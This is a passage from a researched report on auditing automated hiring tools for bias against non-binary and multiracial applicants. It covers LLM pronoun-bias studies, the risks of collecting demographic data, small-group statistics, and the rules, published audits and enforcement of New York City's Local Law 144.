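The other study found a difference in non-binary people's favour. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) rewrote 550 statements, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", with different pronouns and genders, and asked nine models whether each version was fair. GPT-4o Mini answered "fair" 5.2 percentage points more often for non-binary people than for women, and 9.8 points more often than for men. Most of the other models showed the same order.

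GPT-4o Mini was more lenient and 4.6 points less accurate on statements about non-binary people than on those about women. Half the original statements were fair and half unfair, so the two figures together imply that nearly all the extra "fair" answers went to statements that people had labelled unfair.

Fernandes and colleagues suspect that the models learned to link non-binary people with fairness because texts about them often discuss equality and inclusion. The wording may also matter, because "She" is enough to indicate a woman, but the researchers had to write "They, a non-binary person", which draws more attention to gender.

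None of these studies tested a model released in 2026, so the current rates could be quite different. Some new research still leaves out non-binary people. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (October 2026) compares only men and women because its benchmark, the official US employment statistics, has only those two categories.

None of these tests measures who gets a job or a loan. A model's accuracy in using "xe" doesn't show whether it would rank an applicant lower for listing that pronoun. A model that approves of a non-binary person's claim to a raise might not recommend hiring that person.

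A more direct test would give a hiring tool pairs of résumés that differ only in the stated pronouns or gender. Researchers have long tested employers similarly, by sending out made-up résumés with different names. Testing a tool this way could detect the oppositional sexism that guessing gender from names misses, without requiring real applicants to disclose anything. But it would miss harm from real differences between people's records, such as when a tool fails to match a degree certificate in an applicant's former name.

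### The costs of being counted

To find out how real non-binary applicants fare, an auditor usually has to ask people their gender. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) describes the risks of collecting such data, several of which are especially serious for non-binary people.

The most immediate risk is exposure. An employer can use answers about gender to discriminate, and a person who is not out at work loses control over who knows. Removing names may not help much, because the only non-binary employee in an office is easy to recognise from job title and age. State agencies also increasingly request and obtain data from companies. Where a government is hostile to non-binary people, a list of them is much more dangerous than a list of men or women.

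Data can also be reused for a new purpose. Andrus and Villeneuve give the example of PATTERN, a US government tool for assessing prisoners' risk of reoffending and planning their programmes. In March 2020, officials told the Bureau of Prisons to use it to decide who could move to home confinement during the pandemic. A person who states their gender for a fairness audit can't be sure the answer will be used only for that audit.

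People who know these risks may stop answering. After users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer of them disclosed it. Communities that have already faced intrusive data collection by institutions have particular reason to be distrustful.

Distrust can also bias the audit. Suppose 40 non-binary people apply, but only the 20 who feel safest disclose that they are non-binary. If the employer selects 9 of those 20 and 3 of the others, the published selection rate for non-binary applicants is 45%, while the true rate is 30%. The audit overstates the rate because the non-binary row omits the applicants whom the employer selected less often.

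A single answer can also become outdated. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that gender can change over time and recommend letting people update their records. An auditor who relies on a five-year-old answer may put someone in a group they once chose but no longer belong to.

### The costs of staying invisible, and the case for not asking

Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* lists hidden discrimination and invisibility to important institutions among the risks of not using demographic data. Andrus and Villeneuve, who worked at the same organisation, describe a familiar cycle in which a company releases a system, people report egregious discrimination, and the company rushes to fix it. Less obvious discrimination may never be discovered.

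Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US states and localities often left race out of their data, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were. Non-binary people face the same problem whenever a form has no option for them. They can each describe what happened to them, but an employer can dismiss each case as an exception.

The case for not collecting the data is strongest when the audit is unlikely to help. Everyone who answers takes a risk, but they benefit only if the company finds a problem and fixes it. That is unlikely if the company has no plan to act, or if so few non-binary people will answer that the figure would mean little.

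Partnership on AI adds that measuring bias can distract from the question of whether a system should exist, and gives the example of scores that help decide whether to hold someone in jail before trial. Adding a non-binary row to an audit of those scores would not answer the objection that a court is punishing people based on statistics about others.

Researchers who decline to collect data on non-binary people can still interview them about how a system treats them, or run small studies with volunteers. Interviews can reveal problems that a selection rate wouldn't, such as a form that rejects the title "Mx". But they can't show how common those problems are, so they are a weak substitute for the missing data when an employer disputes that a pattern exists.

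If an auditor asks about gender, making the question voluntary lets the people who bear the risk of disclosure decide whether to answer. Offering "non-binary" and "prefer not to say" as separate answers keeps refusals out of the non-binary figures. As with race, an independent organisation could hold the answers and give the auditor only group results.

Andrus and Villeneuve would go further and let people pool their data in a trust or cooperative, whose members could help decide which categories to use and what counts as fair treatment. Non-binary members could then choose whether to appear alone or with transgender people. But companies have little reason to work with a trust or cooperative unless someone requires it. Even a well-run trust can expose people who never joined, because others can use data about its members to make guesses about similar people.

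## Very small groups and New York City's hiring audits

Even if every non-binary and multiracial applicant answered an employer's demographic questions, there might be too few of them to produce a reliable selection rate. In a group of only a handful, one or two decisions can make a fair tool look biased or hide a real bias. This is the strongest practical reason for leaving a group out of an audit.

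New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, lets auditors leave out some figures for small groups. The example table in the city's rules has enough detail to work out which figures they could leave out.

### How chance affects a small group's selection rate

The tool selected 44 of the 98 women of two or more races in the table, or 44.9%. That figure is exact for these women, but an auditor usually wants to know how the tool treats applicants like them in general, and another 98 such women would probably have had a slightly different rate.

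Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range that comes from a method that captures the underlying rate about 95% of the time. The simplest formula is:

interval = rate ± 1.96 × √[rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of applicants]

For 44 of 98, the margin is 9.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 35% to 55%.

The table below adds intervals to four of the 14 combinations of race and sex from *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York. White men are the reference because they have the highest selection rate. The intervals for the rates use Wilson's version of the formula, which works better for small groups.

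| Group | Selected | Selection rate | 95% interval | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 215 of 412 | 52.2% | 47% to 57% | 1.00 | |
| Black men | 95 of 226 | 42.0% | 36% to 49% | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.96 |
| Women of two or more races | 44 of 98 | 44.9% | 35% to 55% | 0.86 | 0.68 to 1.09 |
| Native American women | 7 of 17 | 41.2% | 22% to 64% | 0.79 | 0.44 to 1.40 |

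Under the four-fifths rule, the tool passes for Black men and fails for Native American women. Yet the evidence of a gap is much stronger for Black men, because their whole interval is below 1.00. The tool might select Native American women at less than half the rate of White men, or at a higher rate than White men. If it had selected one more Native American woman, their ratio would have been 0.90.

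Non-binary groups are often this small. A 2021 study of biographies included 21 non-binary professors and 10,677 described as "she". If a classifier were right about half the people in each group, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points for the non-binary professors and one point for the larger group. Collecting somewhat more data would not help much, because halving the margin takes four times as many people.

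### Why a wide interval is not evidence of equal treatment

An employer could accurately report that it found "no statistically significant difference" for Native American women, but 17 people are too few to tell whether the tool selects them as often as White men or half as often.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, a tool selects 6 of 20 non-binary applicants and half of the 500 men. The interval for the non-binary applicants' selection rate runs from 15% to 52%, which includes the men's rate. If the tool's long-run rate for non-binary people really is 30%, an auditor who tested groups of 20 against a rate of 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, would detect the gap only about 42% of the time. With groups of 200, the auditor would almost always detect it.

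This gives employers an awkward incentive, because the smaller a group is, the easier it is to find nothing wrong. An auditor who claims that a tool treats a group equally should have to show that the data rule out any gap large enough to matter. One reasonable standard would be to require the whole interval for the impact ratio to be above 0.80. In the city's example, a group selected at the same rate as White men would need nearly 90 members to meet that standard. For a smaller group, there usually isn't enough data yet to tell whether the tool treats it equally.

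Treating 7 selections among 17 applicants as proof of discrimination would be the opposite mistake. If every applicant in the example had the same chance of selection, a group of 17 would have seven or fewer selections more than a third of the time.

### Combining years or employers

Publishing intervals takes almost no effort, but narrowing them requires data on more people. The simplest way for an auditor to get it is to combine several years of results. If the tool selected 6 of 20 non-binary applicants in each of three years, the combined result would be 18 of 60. The rate would still be 30%, but the interval would narrow to between 20% and 43%, which no longer includes the men's 50%.

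But combining the years could hide changes in the tool. Yearly results of 2, 6 and 10 also add up to 18, so the combined rate would hide a large improvement, or a large decline if the order were reversed. Applicants from the first year would also wait two more years for a finding about how the tool treated them.

Combining employers is quicker but can create a gap that doesn't exist at any of them. Suppose two employers use the same tool with different cut-off scores:

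| | Employer A | Employer B | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men selected | 180 of 300 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Non-binary applicants selected | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Each employer selects non-binary applicants and men at the same rate. The combined ratio is low only because most non-binary applicants applied to the more selective employer. An auditor can avoid this by comparing the groups within each employer and then averaging the gaps. Even then, averaging across ten employers can hide one employer's poor treatment of a group.

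### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between trusting a small group's own rate and replacing it with everyone's. It moves each group's rate towards the overall rate, and it moves small groups the furthest:

estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

w = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of people in the group, and a larger k pulls the groups' rates closer together. Statisticians usually estimate k from the data. It is large when the rates differ by little more than chance would explain.

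In the earlier example, the overall selection rate is 47.2%. With k set at 40, the method gives these estimates:

| Group's result | Own rate | w | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 0.33 | 41.5% |
| 60 of 200 | 30% | 0.83 | 32.9% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0.33 | 31.5% |

Across many groups, such estimates are on average closer to the truth than the raw rates, because extreme results in small groups are often partly luck. But a small group that the tool treats badly will appear better treated than it is. The estimate of 41.5% would raise the non-binary applicants' impact ratio from 0.60 to about 0.83, and the tool would pass.

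Partial pooling treats small groups as probably similar to everyone else, which is close to assuming what the audit is meant to test. An auditor could instead pull the rate for Black-and-White applicants towards the average of the Black and White rates. That might well be more accurate if people treat multiracial applicants as somewhere between Black and White applicants, but it would hide prejudice against people for being mixed-race. Partial pooling is therefore better for deciding which tools to investigate first than for concluding that a tool is fair, and auditors should report the raw rate and number of applicants beside the estimate.

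### Worst-group ratios

A worst-group ratio divides the lowest selection rate of any group by the highest. Its big advantage is that a large group's good result can't offset a small group's bad one. Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan's method, which compares every subgroup with every other, produces such ratios.

The worst-group ratio is also very sensitive to chance. The more small groups an auditor includes, the more likely it is that one will have an unusually low rate and another an unusually high one. In the city's example, the worst-group ratio is 0.79, for Native American women. If one more Native American woman had been selected, the worst-off group would be Black men, at 0.81.

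An auditor could publish the worst ratio with its interval and the size of the group, and treat a low ratio for a tiny group as a reason to look at individual cases. This seems better than flagging only groups whose whole interval is below 1.00, because very small groups would then almost never be flagged, however the tool treats them. In the table above, that rule would flag Black men but not Native American women.

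### What individual cases can add

If a tool rejected 14 non-binary applicants, an auditor can read all 14 records. The auditor can also run a paired résumé test, like the one suggested earlier for pronouns, by deleting a line about running a multiracial student group from a rejected application and scoring it again. If the score rises, the auditor has found a problem without a large sample.

This takes time, and the auditor needs to be able to run the tool, which employers and vendors may not allow. It can show that a problem exists but not how many people it affects. It also doesn't help much if the tool ranks people on hundreds of weak signals, since removing any one of them may make no visible difference.

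### Hiding small numbers to protect privacy

Privacy is a second reason to leave small groups out of a published table, and better statistics can't remove it. If an employer had one non-binary applicant and published a selection rate of 0%, anyone who knew that person had applied would learn that the tool had rejected them. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% also reveals the result for every member of a larger group.

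Statistical agencies often deal with this by suppressing any cell below a minimum size. Hiding a single cell may not be enough. If a table gives 1,000 applicants in total, 500 men and 480 women, a reader can subtract to find the 20 in the hidden row, and can use the same method to work out how many of them the tool selected. The agency then has to hide a second cell or give only rounded totals.

Withholding figures for very small groups protects people's privacy from colleagues and neighbours, but it also shields the employer from scrutiny. A regulator or independent auditor could still see the full figures in confidence. The published table could state that a group was too small to show, so that readers don't mistake a missing row for a group with no applicants.

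### Local Law 144 step by step

New York's City Council passed the law in 2021, and DCWP began enforcing it in July 2023. It applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. For an employer, the process works like this:

1. An independent auditor tests the tool no more than a year before the employer uses it.
2. The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants.
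3. The auditor calculates selection rates (or scoring rates, the share of each group above the median score) and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two.
4. The auditor counts the people whose category is unknown and who are therefore not in those calculations.
5. The employer publishes a summary on its website and gives candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool.

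New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, the bill that became Local Law 144, refers to the categories that employers must report to the federal government rather than listing its own. The Rules of the City of New York define a "category" as one that appears on the EEO-1. A change to that federal form would therefore probably change the city's audits.

Both example tables in the rule use only male and female as sex categories, and the rule doesn't require a third. Auditors may add one because the law sets only a minimum, but few go beyond that minimum.

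It is less clear how to count a person who answered "non-binary". Their gender isn't unknown, but the required table has no row for it, so an auditor may well count them as unknown. This can remove them from the race figures too, because the auditor in the city's first example excludes the 250 unknowns from every calculation. A Black non-binary applicant would then be missing from the row for Black applicants, even though the employer knew their race. An auditor could easily avoid this by excluding such people only from the sex comparison.

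### The ban on guessing, and what auditors may use instead

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, bars auditors from filling these gaps with imputed or inferred data. This keeps methods such as BISG, which rarely identify multiracial people correctly, out of the city's audits, but it also means that anyone who doesn't answer stays in the unknown count.

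If an employer has too little data for a "statistically significant" audit, one of its two alternatives is to use other employers' records of the same tool. It can rely on such an audit only if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The employers need not be hiring for similar jobs, so differences between them can create or hide a gap in the combined records.

The other is test data, which the rules define as anything that isn't historical data. DCWP requires only that the auditor explain where it came from and why it was necessary. DCWP also hasn't defined a statistically significant audit. The phrase is odd, since significance applies to a particular comparison. The same records might be enough to compare men with women but too few to compare White men with Native American women.

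### What the 2% option removes

The final version of the rule, which DCWP adopted in April 2023, added both the count of unknowns and an exception for small groups, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Notice of Adoption for NYC Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*. If a category makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may leave out its impact ratio. The summary must still give:

- the auditor's justification for leaving it out
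- the number of applicants in the category
- the category's selection rate or scoring rate

Readers lose very little if auditors omit a small group's impact ratio but still publish its selection rate. In the city's first example, Native American applicants are 1.6% of the total, so an auditor could omit their ratio. A reader could still calculate it by dividing the group's selection rate of 43.9% by the White rate of 51.7%, which gives 0.85.

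But many readers won't do that calculation, and the omitted figures can be the ones that matter most. Among the 14 combinations of race and sex, an auditor could omit the ratios for Native American men, Native American women and Pacific Islander women. The ratio for Native American women is the only one of the 14 below 0.80. Without it, every impact ratio in the example would pass the four-fifths rule.

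The 2% threshold is also a poor test of reliability, because it depends on a group's share of applicants instead of its size. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 1,999, whose selection rate would have a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The city's second example has 168 applicants, so a group of four is above 2% and the auditor must report its ratio. Pacific Islander men are one such group, and their scoring rate of 75%, or three people out of four, ties for the highest in the table.

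Nor does the option protect privacy, since the auditor must still publish the number of people in the group and their rate.

Some auditors complained in 2025 that the option to omit groups below 2% removes multiracial applicants. It would not do so in the city's first example, where people of two or more races are 8.2% of applicants and the men and women among them are each above 2%. But if they were 3% of an employer's applicants, and half of them were women, the auditor could omit the separate ratios for multiracial men and women, though not the ratio for the whole group. The audit would then not show whether the tool treated the men and women differently. If an auditor added a non-binary category, it would fall below 2% of applicants at most employers.

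### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, a study presented at the FAccT conference in 2025, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no public register, so the six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching employers' and auditors' websites. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

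In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. The 2% option often removed the ratios for Pacific Islander and Native American applicants. The study does not mention multiracial applicants among the groups often removed.

An earlier study by Wright and colleagues, which Gerchick and colleagues summarise, found 13 audit reports containing 386 impact ratios in total. A fifth of the ratios had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups.

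Missing demographic data was a much larger problem than the 2% option. In 83% of the 116 audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the people with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. For each group, they asked what its selection rate would be if all the people with missing data belonged to it and the tool had rejected them all, or selected them all:

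lowest rate = selected ÷ (applied + missing)

highest rate = (selected + missing) ÷ (applied + missing)

In the city's first example, the tool selected 96 of 213 applicants of two or more races, but the figures leave out another 250 people. Depending on how many of those people belong to this group and were selected, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 20.7% to 74.7%. Its impact ratio, published as 0.87, could be anywhere from 0.40 to 1.45.

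In the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80 on this calculation. The researchers acknowledge that its assumption is extreme, because the missing people are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed that the missing people had the same racial and sex mix as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. That assumption may be too mild for people whose identity isn't on the form, because they have more reason than most to leave it blank.

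The data auditors did have was sometimes of little use. Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data, and the researchers could not tell which kind the rest used. In some audits with test data, the auditor used a random-number generator to score invented applicants. A large enough set of random scores will show almost no gap between groups, regardless of how the real tool scores people.

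Audit reports from JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington, all on tools from the vendor HireVue, seemed to include results from the same analyses, which combined employers' records. A multiracial applicant to one of these companies could not tell how much of the audit concerned that company's own hiring.

These findings come only from employers that published an audit. Employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their software, and those that expect a bad result have a reason to decide it doesn't. Unpublished audits could therefore show quite different results.

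### A stricter standard for incomplete data

Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring auditors to publish selection rates and impact ratios for applicants who did not give their race or sex, and to show how far the missing answers could change each group's result.

If the city's first example also included the number of unknown applicants the tool selected, say 60 of 250, the possible impact ratio for people of two or more races would narrow from 0.40–1.45 to 0.46–1.11. That range is still wide, but the unknown applicants' selection rate would be 24%, half the rate for everyone else, which would be a good reason to find out who they were.

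This standard would take little extra work, because the employer already knows whom the tool selected. It would identify non-binary applicants only if the employer offered that answer on its form and the auditor reported at least how many applicants chose it. Gerchick and colleagues also want audits to cover more characteristics, such as disability, pregnancy and age. They found that nearly every auditor reported only the groups that the law requires.

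### Enforcement and amendments as of December 2026

An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool every day for a year could in theory cost more than half a million dollars. The penalties are for failing to audit, publish the results or give notice. This law doesn't require an employer to act if its audit shows a large gap between groups. People who believe a tool has discriminated against them can sue or complain to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces a separate law.

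Enforcement was weak in the early years. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by DCWP when they wrote their study. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the agency's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

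DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, has since made enforcing existing laws central to the city's approach to AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. *Don’t Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the agency has more money and staff and a new data-analysis division. The alert advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. No penalty under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by early December 2026.

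The required race and sex categories do not appear to have changed either. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but does not change the audit rules. In October the council held a hearing on a package of AI bills. The bills that Tomkowitz (2026) describes in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cover matters such as chatbots, deepfakes and outside testing of AI systems before sale. None would add a row to a hiring audit. Stricter enforcement would probably lead more employers to publish audits, but DCWP can't penalise an employer for omitting a non-binary row that the rules don't require.
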